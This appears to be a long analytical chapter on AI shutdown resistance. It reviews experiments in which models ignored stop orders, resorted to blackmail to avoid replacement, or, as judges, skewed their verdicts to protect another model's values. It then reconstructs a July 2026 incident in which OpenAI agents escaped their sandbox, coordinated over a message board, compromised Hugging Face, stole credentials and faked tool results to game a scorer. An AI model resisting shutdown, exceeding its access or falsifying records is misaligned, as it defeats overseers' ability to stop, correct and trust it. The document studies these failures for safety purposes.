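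Inconsistent preferences don't make a model safe, because the theorems show only that certain agents will interfere with their shutdown buttons. They don't rule out interference by other agents. A model with no stable goals might obstruct a shutdown because its instructions put finishing the task first, or because it is imitating a character from a story. Such resistance would be harder to predict than resistance from Thornley's agents, though perhaps easier to remove by changing the instructions.

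The theorems also assume a single agent with a single button, whereas a language model may run as thousands of instances. Shutting down one instance need not set back its goal if others are working on the same task, so it has less instrumental reason to resist. It would have more reason to resist an order that stopped every instance or withdrew the model altogether. A developer who tests how a model reacts when one session ends may therefore learn little about how it would react to the full shutdown needed in a runaway event.

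## Controlled experiments: what models do when told they will be shut down

Experiments can show what real models do when someone tries to stop them, whether or not those models have the stable preferences that the theorems assume. In the best-known experiment, Jeremy Schlatter, Benjamin Weinstein-Raun and Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research ran a maths test more than 100,000 times on thirteen models. They published the results in *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (2026).

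Each model had to solve a list of easy problems, running a command to get the next one. Partway through, a message warned that the next request would start a script that shut the model down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. According to Thorstad, the three most capable models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4) resisted in 88 to 95 per cent of runs.

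In those runs, nobody had told the models to allow the shutdown. Asking them to do so cut resistance to 0 per cent for GPT-5 and 2 per cent for o3, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted in 67 per cent of runs when told to comply even if the task was unfinished. Its rate fell to 2 per cent only when the researchers told it that shutdown took priority over "literally any other instruction".

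Most models also resisted shutdown more often when the instruction to allow it was in the system prompt, the text a model reads before the user's message. Developers put standing rules there and train models to rank them above the user's message. A company that puts its stop rule in the system prompt may therefore get less obedience than it expects.

Thorstad argues that the problem was largely with Grok 4 and that the results for the other twelve models could count as evidence against widespread resistance. That is a fair reading of the runs that included an instruction to comply with shutdown. But a company that forgot to include that instruction would have had trouble shutting down any of the three most capable models.

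### An unfinished task or a wish to survive?

Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), of Google DeepMind, suspected that the models were confused about which instruction took priority. They rebuilt the test for Gemini 2.5 Pro and ran each version 1,000 times. They counted anything except immediately requesting the next problem as a failure to comply.

| Version of the test | Gemini complied at once |
|---|---|
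| No instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Advance instruction to comply | 84% |
| Instruction that shutdown outranks the task, with an explanation of how to comply | 100% |
| The same, plus a warning that a newer model will replace Gemini and its machine will be wiped | 100% |
| Original instructions, but the shutdown comes after Gemini has submitted its answers | 100% |

The threat of replacement did not make Gemini resist more, and Gemini did not resist after finishing the task. Both would be expected if it had been trying to survive. The clarified instructions also removed the behaviour in o3 and o4-mini, in 500 runs each. Gemini's written reasoning supports the same explanation. In 89 per cent of the runs where it failed to comply despite the advance instruction, that reasoning expressed uncertainty about whether the shutdown message was part of the real challenge.

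Schlatter and his co-authors replied that they never claimed the models wanted to survive. Their explanation, as their title suggests, is that models resist shutdown to finish a task. They dispute that clear instructions eliminate the behaviour, since Grok 4 still resisted in 2 per cent of runs under their most emphatic wording. Rajamanoharan and Nanda tried Palisade's wording in their version of the test and found it less effective than their own. The two don't claim that their wording would work everywhere, and 1,000 runs without a failure are still compatible with a true failure rate of about 0.3 per cent.

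The remaining disagreement is about how worrying this explanation is. An agent that avoids shutdown so that it can finish its task is doing what the argument from instrumental convergence predicts. Nanda replies that another sentence in the prompt can overrule a goal given in the prompt, but might not overrule one acquired in training. He and Rajamanoharan therefore treat the maths test as evidence of the risk of accidents, in which neither the user nor the model intends harm.

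If the freight company's delivery agent ignored a stop order, the extra copies would cost the company the same whether or not the agent was confused, but confusion would be much easier to fix. The company would still have to anticipate the conflict between the order and the agent's task. The instructions that worked on Gemini explicitly mentioned shutdown, and no operator can list every order that an agent might treat as an obstacle to its task.

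### Blackmail in a simulated company

Lynch, Wright and colleagues (2025) gave models control of an email account at a fictional company. In the version Thorstad describes, Claude could work out from the emails that a supervisor planned to shut it down at five o'clock and was having an affair. Claude threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. Leading models from several developers used blackmail in 79 to 96 per cent of runs.

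An unfinished task can't fully explain these results. Most models still resorted to blackmail when the researchers gave them no explicit goal and said that the replacement model would have the same goals. Some wrote that self-preservation was critical, and others wrote that they had been good for the company, so shutting them down must be bad for it. The researchers suspected a mixture of self-preservation, poor reasoning and suspicion of the set-up.

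This is the best experimental evidence for something like a survival motive, but it is not strong. A model's written reasoning may not reflect what caused its behaviour. The scenario also resembles a thriller, and a model trained on a lot of fiction may have just continued the plot. The researchers noted that they had deliberately removed gentler options, so the model had to choose between failure and harm, and that they knew of no such blackmail in real use.

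### Less dramatic scenarios

Blackmail almost disappears in more ordinary settings. *The Shadow Self* (Chen, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models in computer-generated workplace scenarios, 1,396 of which passed quality checks. Nobody in these scenarios asks for anything harmful, and the model always has at least one harmless way to solve its problem. In one example, a hospital's AI system is falling behind on summaries of patient records while more ambulances arrive, and it can speed up the work by sending the records to an outside service.

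Each scenario was built around one of five possible motives for misbehaviour. When the motive was resisting shutdown or restrictions, models took the harmful action in 15.8 per cent of cases. The threat of shutdown only supplied the pressure, and the harmful action could be a lie, a leak of private data or a corrupt deal, so this figure does not measure how often models refused to shut down. The average across all motives was 20.9 per cent, and the highest rate was 26 per cent, when the motive was saving effort. Chen and colleagues think models may do better under threat of shutdown because developers have focused safety training on it.

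Models resorted to blackmail only 0.3 per cent of the time in scenarios designed to tempt them into it. Some of the models differed from those in the 2025 experiment, but differences between the scenarios must explain much of such a large gap. Neither figure therefore measures a fixed trait of the models.

Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Instrumental Choices*, varied the circumstances more systematically. They gave ten models seven computing jobs, each with an approved procedure and a shortcut that usually broke the rules. In one job, the agent had to finish its analyses before its virtual machine was shut down. It could ask for an extension or interfere with the shutdown controls.

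The models took a shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1 per cent. Two Gemini models accounted for two-thirds of these cases, taking the shortcut in about 17 per cent of their runs, compared with 2 per cent for the other eight models. Two of the eight versions of each job permitted the shortcut, so the overall figure doesn't measure how often the models disobeyed. It also isn't specific to shutdown.

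The comparisons between versions are more useful. When the researchers blocked the approved procedure, leaving the shortcut as the only way to succeed, the rate rose by 15.7 percentage points. Telling the agent that success was critical had no comparable effect. The increase after blocking fits the maths test, in which a model that obeyed could not finish its problems. An operator could probably prevent some resistance by giving agents a legitimate way to save or hand over unfinished work before they stop.

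### Stop requests in the middle of ordinary work

The most direct recent evidence on whether agents stop when told to comes from *ShutdownMod*, which inserts a stop request partway through a recording of an agent's work. It uses 50 tasks or sessions from each of three collections: SWE-bench Verified, a standard programming test; Terminal-Bench 2, a standard test of command-line work; and a set of real conversations between developers and coding agents. It tests seven models with six wordings of the request at ten positions in each recording, for a total of 63,000 trials.

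An agent has good reason to doubt a stop request that appears in its working text, because an attacker could have put it there. The researchers therefore digitally signed each request and let the agent ask for it to be checked. With signed requests, the models failed to comply in 0.8 per cent of trials on SWE-bench, 3.6 per cent on Terminal-Bench and 1.4 per cent on the real conversations.

The researchers had also run the two standard tests without signatures. In a further trial, they gave each model 32 false stop requests, hidden in files and query results that it would read while working. The right response was to carry on. The table gives the results for Terminal-Bench.

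| Model | Ignored or refused a signed request | Ignored or refused an unsigned request | Stopped for a false request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

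Gemini's results in the middle column show high compliance, but it also stopped for most of the false requests. If a company's agents behaved this way, anyone who could insert a sentence into a file could halt them. Fable 5 obeyed every signed request but ignored nearly a quarter of the unsigned ones, roughly as a careful employee would treat an anonymous note. Counting every failure to stop as resistance would therefore give a misleading picture of both models.

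It's less clear that the signatures themselves made the difference, because the signed version also included the name of a trusted operator and exact instructions for stopping. These additions resemble the clarified instructions that worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro. On Terminal-Bench, most of the failures in which a model called the request suspicious came from Qwen, which seldom used the check that would have shown whether the request was genuine.

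Some agents carried on even after a check had confirmed the request. On the real conversations, 61 per cent of the failures came after such a confirmation. Kimi, for example, verified a scheduled shutdown and then postponed it because its finished work was "unsubmitted". When told to stop because it had nearly used up its budget, Kimi treated the order as a deadline and wrote that it needed to "quickly apply the fix before running out of budget".

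In the two standard tests, the agents seldom refused explicitly. Most of those that failed to comply just issued the next command, so a monitor that looked only for explicit refusals would have missed them. Failure rates also depended on when the request came, but the direction varied by model. DeepSeek's failure rate on SWE-bench rose from 1.6 per cent near the beginning of a recording to 6.1 per cent near the end, when it often had little left to do. Qwen's rate on Terminal-Bench fell from 21.6 to 2.9 per cent, mainly because it less often treated the request as suspicious.

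If an operator sent a signed stop request to 1,000 copies of an agent, and they behaved as the models did on Terminal-Bench, about 117 copies of Qwen would keep working, but only three copies of GPT-5.6-Sol would. If the copies can multiply, three are enough to restart a runaway event. A second request might stop them, but the experiment did not test this, because each trial ended after the model responded to a single request.

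*ShutdownMod* also does not measure resistance before a stop request arrives, so an agent that persuaded its operator never to send one would get a perfect score. Because the researchers blocked the agents' commands during the two standard tests, the results show which reply a model gave to a stop request, not whether anything stopped running.

### Models that protect other models

Several experiments in 2026 looked at what a model does when a different model is threatened. Fortune (2026) reported on University of California research into "peer preservation", in which a model acts to keep another from being shut down. Models did this more often when they knew that other models existed in the scenario. The researchers suggested that models might be copying the way people protect one another, or might have a general aversion to harming other agents. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues caution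 that such tests often put the model under specialised kinds of pressure, so the behaviour may be rarer in ordinary work.

Models may also protect each other's behaviour from retraining. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, asked models to judge whether a Claude model had complied with an operator's instruction in each of 18 recorded conversations. The Claude model had refused on ethical grounds in every conversation, so the correct answer was always no. The researchers then changed what the prompt said about how developers would use the answer.

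Claude Mythos Preview judged conversations incorrectly 86 per cent of the time when an answer of "non-compliant" would help train future models not to refuse. On the same conversations, its error rate fell to 17 per cent when an answer of "compliant" would help train future models not to comply. A stricter definition of compliance reduced the error rate in the first case to 7 per cent, but the model then often declined to answer. Judges from other developers made far fewer errors, but this doesn't show that they are more honest in general, because the researchers had chosen conversations about values that Claude models tend to defend.

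The model being judged did not face shutdown in this experiment, but the result is still relevant to halting a runaway event. Companies increasingly use one model to monitor another. If the monitor's verdict depends on what will happen to the model it is monitoring, $T_{\text{detect}}$ could grow without anyone noticing. Telling a monitor that its alarm will trigger a shutdown might therefore be a mistake, although nobody appears to have tested this.

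### Have the rates fallen?

Blackmail rates on the original test have fallen sharply. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in up to 96 per cent of runs, and that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has done so. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026), a replication with several models, found no harmful action in 48 runs of the published blackmail and corporate espionage scenarios. So few runs can't rule out a rate of several per cent, and the study concludes that a real test would need harder and less public scenarios.

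A model could score better because it has become safer, because it has learned the right answer to a famous test, or because it recognises that it is being tested. Anthropic investigated how much a model learns beyond the test. Training a model on examples of good behaviour in scenarios very similar to the test reduced its rate of misbehaviour only from 22 to 15 per cent. Adding an explanation of the values behind each choice reduced it to 3 per cent. Training on quite different examples, in which the model advised a user facing an ethical dilemma, worked about as well on the test and also improved behaviour in other situations.

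Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a blackmail rate near zero after training on artificial scenarios resembling the blackmail test, but it misbehaved much more often than later models in situations unlike its training. Its low score on that test was therefore a poor guide to its behaviour elsewhere. The later models' improvement on other tests is better evidence of progress.

It is harder to rule out that the models recognised the test. Anthropic's unbroken run of perfect scores begins with Claude Haiku 4.5, which often said that it was in a test. According to the model's system card (Anthropic's report on its abilities and risks), quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, Anthropic withheld the full results for blackmail and two related scenarios for this reason. The company expected that Haiku had also recognised the test on many occasions without saying so, and did not trust the results to represent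 behaviour in a real emergency.

Models can behave very differently when they believe they are being tested. In the 2025 blackmail experiment, Claude Opus 4 chose blackmail in 55 per cent of the runs where it said it believed the situation was real and in 6.5 per cent of those where it said it was a test. This suggests that tests can understate the danger. But these beliefs were not randomly assigned, so something else in those runs might explain part of the difference.

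Other results are less clear. GPT-4.1 took harmful actions in 21.25 per cent of 400 scenarios when Chen and colleagues told it that its situation was real, and in 18.75 per cent when they told it that it was simulated. That difference of ten scenarios could easily be due to chance. In a scenario that Lynch and colleagues ran in 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly interfered with its employer's research in 7 of the 12 runs where it mentioned a possible test and in 4 of the 8 where it did not. Suspecting a test evidently didn't make it behave well, but 20 runs are too few to conclude more.

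Tests built from recordings of real work are less obvious, though perhaps not by enough. *ShutdownMod* asked two other models to estimate the probability that a transcript came from a test. Their average estimate for the real developer conversations rose from 43 to 79 per cent once these contained a shutdown exchange, compared with about 95 and 98 per cent for the two standard benchmarks. But their estimate for transcripts from actual deployments in a separate collection was 81 per cent, so they often mistook real use for a test. An agent that made the same mistake might treat a genuine stop order as an exercise.

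Anthropic has become less confident about alignment overall, despite better scores. In the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, it rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, up from very low. It attributes the change to greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. Those incidents involved behaviour that the blackmail test was not designed to measure.

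### From a test rate to a real one

How often agents will resist shutdown in practice depends on how often a situation that invites resistance arises and how often the agent resists when it does. If an operator has to interrupt one session in 1,000, and the agent ignores 1 per cent of those requests, resistance would occur in one session in 100,000. Even if the blackmail scenario produces a threat 96 per cent of the time, blackmail could still be very rare in practice if an agent almost never learns both that it will be replaced and that its supervisor is having an affair.

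Experiments estimate only the second number, and often for situations that researchers chose because a model had misbehaved in them. Lynch and colleagues warn that they deliberately searched for interesting failures and adjusted the details to suit particular models. A low rate for another model may only mean that they hadn't found the version that would make it fail, so rankings of models based on such scenarios deserve little trust.

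The experiments reliably show that the instructions and the available options strongly affect whether models resist shutdown. Models resist more often when stopping would prevent them from finishing a task, when nobody has told them which instruction takes priority, and when they can't tell who sent the order. An operator can change all three conditions, but this might have little effect on an agent that had acquired a goal of its own in training. *ShutdownMod* tested only goals given in the prompts, and recommends repeating the tests on models deliberately trained to have bad goals.

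A convincing test for a survival motive would shut a model down when it had no work left to protect, with clear and verified instructions, no dramatic storyline, and no sign that the situation was a test. The closest result is that Gemini complied every time after it had submitted its answers, but it may well have recognised the maths test as artificial. Operators can measure how their own agents respond to stop requests without first settling the question of motive. They can insert the requests into recordings of their agents' past work, with the tools, instructions and half-finished jobs the agents would have in a real emergency.

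## An observed runaway event: OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, July 2026

Most of the shutdown experiments tested one model at a time in a setting that researchers controlled. In July 2026 OpenAI lost control of a test that involved tens of thousands of agents. The company was measuring how well its models could attack software, and had reduced their safeguards to see their full ability. Some of the agents left their isolated environment, reached the internet and broke into parts of Hugging Face, an online platform that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI took more than eleven days to notice, and by then the attack was over.

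Two reports on the incident came out on 26 August. OpenAI's technical report covers the attack and the company's response. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined what the agents did between 7 and 13 July. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, and Ryan Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. According to their report, about 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on an internal research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

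### The chances to stop it

The behaviour began in training two months earlier, in May. OpenAI had meant to keep most of its agents apart, but some of them started leaving notes for one another in an internal store of software packages, which became a message board. The table, based on OpenAI's technical report, shows what people knew and did at each stage.

| Date (2026) | What happened | What people did |
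|---|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in a training run posts a note asking others for a missing file | No known response |
| Late May | An internal team sees an agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The leaders of incident response do not learn how significant this is |
| 27 June | Monitoring software raises an alarm, and responders trace it to a hacking evaluation | On-call staff advise that there is no need to stop the run |
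| 4–5 July | Heavy agent activity knocks out the package store, a second alarm goes off, and responders find an unauthorised administrator-level user | OpenAI takes the store offline, rebuilds it and fixes the known flaws |
| 7 July | Hacking evaluations resume | |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again and start a new message board | No known response |
| 11–13 July | Agents compromise parts of Hugging Face | Hugging Face detects the attack and cuts off access |
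| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announces the attack | OpenAI asks, as a customer, whether its own data is affected |
| 19 July | A third monitoring alarm goes off at OpenAI | Responders begin stopping the evaluation |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the Hugging Face attack | It blocks the evaluation completely and starts rebuilding the affected systems |
| 23 July | | Staff report the whole model family shut down and lock its weights |
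| 25 July | | OpenAI stops all training and use of the main model and its derivatives |
| 29 July | Staff find another version of the model still running | They shut it down |

The staff on call on 27 June knew most of the facts, including that agents were using the package store to exchange messages and to reach other parts of the network. OpenAI does not say why they let the run continue. Because the run was a hacking test, the staff may have taken the hacking for normal behaviour, much as the operators at La Porte blamed a toxic leak on a familiar fault.

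Their knowledge didn't reach the people who handled the next alarm. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the leaders responsible for the response on 5 July didn't know about the message board or what the agents' communication meant. They closed the flaw they had found, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the store, which happened to erase the board.

Erasing the board broke the link between the agents, which can be enough to end a cascade, but the break lasted less than a day of testing. The first runs that Wijk and colleagues examined began at about 21:00 UTC on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet three hours later and had a new board by the following afternoon. OpenAI had trained the agents' model during the weeks when the first board existed, and later found that training had reinforced this kind of communication, which deleting the board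 did not undo.

For the same reason, stopping the June run would probably not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. The agents that carried it out came from runs that OpenAI launched on or after 7 July. The company would also have had to keep the model out of further tests until someone understood its behaviour, or isolate those tests much better.

### Where the time went

Suppose the clock starts at 00:06 UTC on 8 July, when agents regained access to the internet. At 08:30 the next morning they ran code on a machine that a customer was renting from Modal, a cloud company. $T_{\text{reach}}$ was therefore about 32 hours. They first ran commands on Hugging Face's own servers at 16:07 on 11 July, 88 hours after the start. OpenAI's alarm went off at 12:03 on 19 July, and responders began stopping the runs at 17:37. The time condition failed by a wide margin:

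$$\underbrace{276\text{ h}}_{\text{detect}} + \underbrace{5.5\text{ h}}_{\text{decide and begin to stop}} > 32\text{ h}$$

Detection took 98 per cent of the time. Even if OpenAI had halted everything the moment the alarm went off, it would have been ten days too late for the Modal customer and almost eight days too late for Hugging Face.

If the timeline starts in June, the failure was a wrong decision rather than slow detection. Agents gained administrator access to the package store at 20:15 on 26 June, and the first alarm went off the next day, at most 28 hours later. That left more than eleven days before agents took over the Modal customer's machine.

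$T_{\text{reach}}$ also depends on which event is chosen as its endpoint. On 26 May, agents in a separate run used other people's leaked credentials to run a small program on Hugging Face's platform. OpenAI has found no evidence connecting this to the July attack, but under a strict definition, $T_{\text{reach}}$ ended then, six weeks before Hugging Face had a serious problem.

OpenAI has since extended its use of software that reads models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. It says the current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. If the remaining steps had taken five and a half hours, that alert would have come soon enough to protect Hugging Face, though perhaps not the Modal customer. This also assumes that staff would have acted on the alert, and they did not act on the one they received on 27 June.

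The five and a half hours on 19 July also did harm. While responders investigated, agents took control of a machine in a research cluster and read 956 stored secrets. These included credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alarm, which might have helped the agents interfere with the next one. If OpenAI's new 30-minute rule had applied to this alarm, the agents would have been stopped before any of this happened.

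Completing the shutdown took much longer than starting it. In the first hours of 20 July, responders ended six processes that agents had created, disabled 311 storage areas that the agents had used for messages, and removed 22 administrator accounts. On 23 July, staff reported that the whole model family had been shut down, but OpenAI dates the end of all training and use of the main model to 25 July and does not explain what was still running in between. In an update on 28 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that it had deactivated and encrypted the model. The next day, staff found another checkpoint (a version saved during training) from the same family still running.

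OpenAI took ten days to get from the first stop to the last, even though it was looking for its own model on computers it controlled. A developer whose model was running on other people's computers would find it much harder to verify that the model had stopped.

### How the agents organised themselves

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. About 1,200 of them found the new message board, where they exchanged over 70,000 messages and files in five days. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Participation grew quickly at first, with 53 agents posting within three hours of the main board's first message and 76 within six. Many more joined when OpenAI launched further batches on 10 and 11 July. OpenAI, not the agents, launched these new instances, and it did not know they were joining the others.

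The attack spread from agent to agent. Early on 11 July, one agent found a way to read files on Hugging Face's servers, and another repeated the result and posted it on the board. The share of the board's agents taking part rose from about 20 per cent to over 90 per cent that day. This is probably the best record so far of a cascade among real AI agents. It doesn't provide a general value for $m$, the average number of further failures each failure causes, because nearly all the agents ran the same model and many were stuck on the same kind of problem. A more varied group might have been harder to recruit.

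The agents divided up the work. The agent that founded the main board was running low on computing budget when it met another agent with the same task and much more budget left, so it handed over its notes. The successor sent out hundreds of assignments. Wijk and colleagues sampled 30 agents at random and found that nine had at some point received work that originated with the successor. Ending the founder's run then would have achieved little, because the work no longer depended on the founder.

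The agents also developed rules for sharing tools. An agent could post a "hold" to stop others from interfering with something, or propose a risky step and invite vetoes. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some began signing their messages cryptographically. These rules often worked badly. One agent allowed only about 40 seconds for vetoes before going ahead, and others overwrote each other's work or ignored requests to pause.

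Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. One wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Wijk and colleagues checked samples of 10 to 30 transcripts and found no agent that had concluded hacking Hugging Face was part of the assignment. A few refused to take part. The agent that had found the leaked Hugging Face credentials vetoed a plan to email a dataset's owner for access, because it judged that this would be manipulating a person. But agents that objected seldom stopped for long. OpenAI describes an agent that paused because it had no authority to harm real infrastructure. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first one carried on.

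No agent is known to have alerted a human. A search of about 1,300 transcripts found only three to six agents that considered it. Some wrote that reporting wasn't their task, and others saw nobody to report to. OpenAI could easily give agents a way to raise an alarm, but the transcripts don't show whether many would use it. The agents had, however, learned to treat the message board as an authority, and one agent worried about an exposed key called for urgent containment there.

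Some agents also falsified records of their own actions. Wijk and colleagues found faked tool results in about 7 per cent of the transcripts. The fakes they noticed were small, obvious tests, and the agents' reasoning suggests that the agents wanted to fool the automated scorer, not people. But investigators depend on the same records to establish what happened and whether a stop has worked. Wijk and colleagues could not rule out having missed more careful falsification, which would be hard to find.

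### Why the attack faded before OpenAI noticed

At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large fraction of the agents on the board stopped running at the same time. By early that day, all eleven agents the investigators identified as the attack's main coordinators were gone. Wijk and colleagues doubt that the agents ran out of budget, because the agents hadn't been discussing a shared deadline. They think some external process probably ended the runs, but they couldn't identify it. OpenAI's technical report doesn't explain it either. A deliberate safety measure seems unlikely, since OpenAI didn't connect its agents with the attack for another eight days.

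The attack was also producing little. The agents had been trying to learn how their test was scored, but they found no useful clues in Hugging Face's systems. Around this time, the successor that had coordinated much of the earlier work seemed to lose interest.

The remaining agents collected more credentials later on 12 July and copied some of Hugging Face's source code early the next day. Hugging Face then revoked their access and had Modal shut them out of the customer's machine. This was about two days after the first command ran on Hugging Face's servers, and the company still did not know who the attacker was. Some agents mistook the loss of access for a technical fault and waited for service to return. Another told the board that its credential had stopped working.

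An unexplained mass exit weakened the attack, and Hugging Face ended it. OpenAI's response did not contribute to stopping it. The damage Hugging Face suffered is therefore a poor guide to how far a similar group of agents would get if its coordinators kept running.

On 19 July, agents running a different internal model found keys and code that earlier agents had left in shared storage, and used them to regain administrator access to OpenAI's own systems. Gruetzemacher's warning about restoring service too early applies here, even though the first group had mostly stopped a week earlier. Ending an instance does not remove what it has left behind, and another instance can use it.

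### Seeking reward on broken tasks

An agent could have done all of this without wanting to survive. The test, ExploitGym, gives an agent software with a specified flaw, which the agent must exploit to retrieve a hidden piece of text as proof. In its first announcement, OpenAI described the models as fixated on finding solutions to the test. But investigators found that within hours of founding the main board, the agents had worked out how to generate the correct text for any task. The agents had also read the paper that introduced the test and concluded that the scorer would check how they had obtained the answer. Most of their later work, including much of the attack, was an attempt to get around this check.

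OpenAI's version of the test had no such check. The agents could have received full marks for the text they already had, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

Wijk and colleagues used AI to classify the reasons that 100 agents gave for joining during the busiest hour. By its labels, 97 agents mentioned information about the scorer or access to it, 89 mentioned finding solutions or other agents' transcripts, and 21 mentioned helping other agents. The investigators did not have time to check these labels closely, but the pattern is clear enough that a survival motive seems unnecessary to explain why the agents joined.

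Several agents volunteered for experiments that were likely to end their runs or ruin their chances of passing, so that others could learn from the result. Most thought they had little to lose, since they expected the scorer to disqualify them for having seen the answer. One still had a very large budget left and hesitated, but gave in after others urged it to sacrifice itself. An agent that cared only about its own reward would have had little reason to help the others. OpenAI suspects that the cooperation came from training in which agents worked together on shared tasks.

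There is good evidence that broken tasks drove much of the behaviour. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as any other. The test's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of its tasks are impossible by the intended route, which is more than the 22 per cent that no OpenAI model had solved. Either that estimate is too high or models had reached some right answers by other routes. On the forum LessWrong, a commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* argued that the test itself was a significant cause and that developers should retire it.

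Retiring ExploitGym would remove only one source of impossible tasks. The first board began in May with a message from an agent that couldn't open a protein database, in a training run unrelated to ExploitGym. Missing files and broken logins are common in ordinary work too. OpenAI is now training its models to recognise impossible tasks and stop safely, which is a more general remedy if it works.

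The motive also matters less to responders than it might seem. To improve their scores, the agents gathered credentials, outside machines and administrator rights, the kinds of resources that, according to the instrumental convergence argument, an agent would seek for almost any goal. The incident doesn't show whether the agents would have resisted a stop order, because neither report describes anyone giving them one. Responders ended the runs from outside, and the July exit seems to have surprised the agents.

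### A warning shot?

Cotra thinks the incident "might be the clearest warning shot we ever get" (Dwarkesh Podcast, *Ajeya Cotra*). It involved over a thousand agents on projects that outlasted individual runs, whereas publicly known cases of cheating six months earlier had typically involved a single agent editing a test or opening an answer file. Cotra fears that a future group of agents could keep a hidden deployment running inside an AI company and draw newer models into it. She expects agents to be capable of keeping such a deployment running within about six months. The July agents made little effort to hide from people. A group that did might leave much less evidence, so the next event could be worse and harder to detect.

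OpenAI also calls the incident a warning shot, but stresses that the agents lacked the protections its customers' models have. When it repeated the test with the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT, the tendency to compromise infrastructure fell more than 100-fold in some cases. A separate model that reviews agents' actions would have flagged many of the dangerous actions.

This is a fair point about OpenAI's products, but it's less reassuring about the company, because developers test their most capable models before adding the usual safeguards. They will keep doing so because they need to know what the models can do. A hundredfold reduction also leaves some risk when tens of thousands of agents are running. Applied evenly to the 700 attackers, it would have left seven. Seven might never have organised themselves as hundreds did, but on 11 July one agent's discovery changed what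 all the others were doing.

Others see a more familiar kind of failure. *What Makes a Warning Shot?* argues that little about the hack was new. In *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure*, the security company Recorded Future treats the agents' abilities as a lesser concern than their operator's failure to monitor them and prepare for unauthorised activity. The timeline supports this, since OpenAI's staff had seen warning signs in May, June and early July. Better monitoring and clearer authority to stop a run might well have prevented the attack.

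That doesn't refute Cotra, who is concerned about agents that would try to avoid the monitoring. The July incident shows that agents can organise and attack on a large scale without human direction, but not that they can stay hidden from a company that is looking for them. There has therefore been no proper test of METR's judgment, early in 2026, that agents could not sustain a rogue deployment against a determined effort to shut it down. The case for the bills and the statement by AI company employees that followed the incident depends partly on how soon one expects agents to become able to do this.

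### How much the investigation could establish

OpenAI came under pressure almost immediately to give a fuller account. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reported on 24 July that OpenAI had promised a technical report but given no date, and that its president, Greg Brockman, had avoided journalists' questions. OpenAI then invited Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt to investigate, and they spent six days at the company.

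OpenAI set the dates, agreed a list of seven questions with the investigators, and could remove non-public information from their report. The investigators could not run the main model. There was so much material that they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of it, although that model had taken part in the attack. They found that it often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reading about. In one case, its summary did not make clear that an agent's behaviour had been malicious and deceptive.

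Commenters on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* objected to all of these conditions. One argued that nobody should call the report independent, because OpenAI had editorial control over it and could refuse future access to investigators it disliked. Another replied that OpenAI had let the investigators return twice when their data proved insufficient. Wijk and colleagues took no payment but used about $400,000 in free computing credits. They say OpenAI removed nothing important beyond what they disclose. They also admit that some of their drafting choices reflected a wish not to discourage other companies from inviting outside investigators.

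Their account of the agents' behaviour is fairly trustworthy for the week it covers. By the third visit, they had about 1,300 transcripts. To check for gaps, they picked 100 messages from the board at random and looked for the agent responsible for each, which they found in 99 cases. If OpenAI had disclosed transcripts selectively, they would probably have failed to trace more of the messages. Their account of the agents' motives is less certain because so much of it passed through GPT-5.6 Sol.

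The investigation did not cover OpenAI's response, so the dates and times of the alarms, decisions and stops come mostly from OpenAI itself. The company's account is more believable because it includes some embarrassing admissions, especially about the decision of 27 June. But no one outside OpenAI has published a check of whether the account is complete.

Because of the same gap, the public evidence is also consistent with agents having set up lasting deployments inside OpenAI after 12 July, as the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel points out (quoted in The Peak's *The tech world is getting nervous about AI safety*). This is only weak evidence that they did. OpenAI says it removed the footholds it knew of and began a full rebuild of the compromised cluster. An outside team could test Patel's suggestion by examining the company's systems and records from 13 July onwards. One of the LessWrong commenters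 wants the law to require such access after serious incidents, on the model of the US agency that investigates plane crashes.

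## The record of deployed AI systems being stopped

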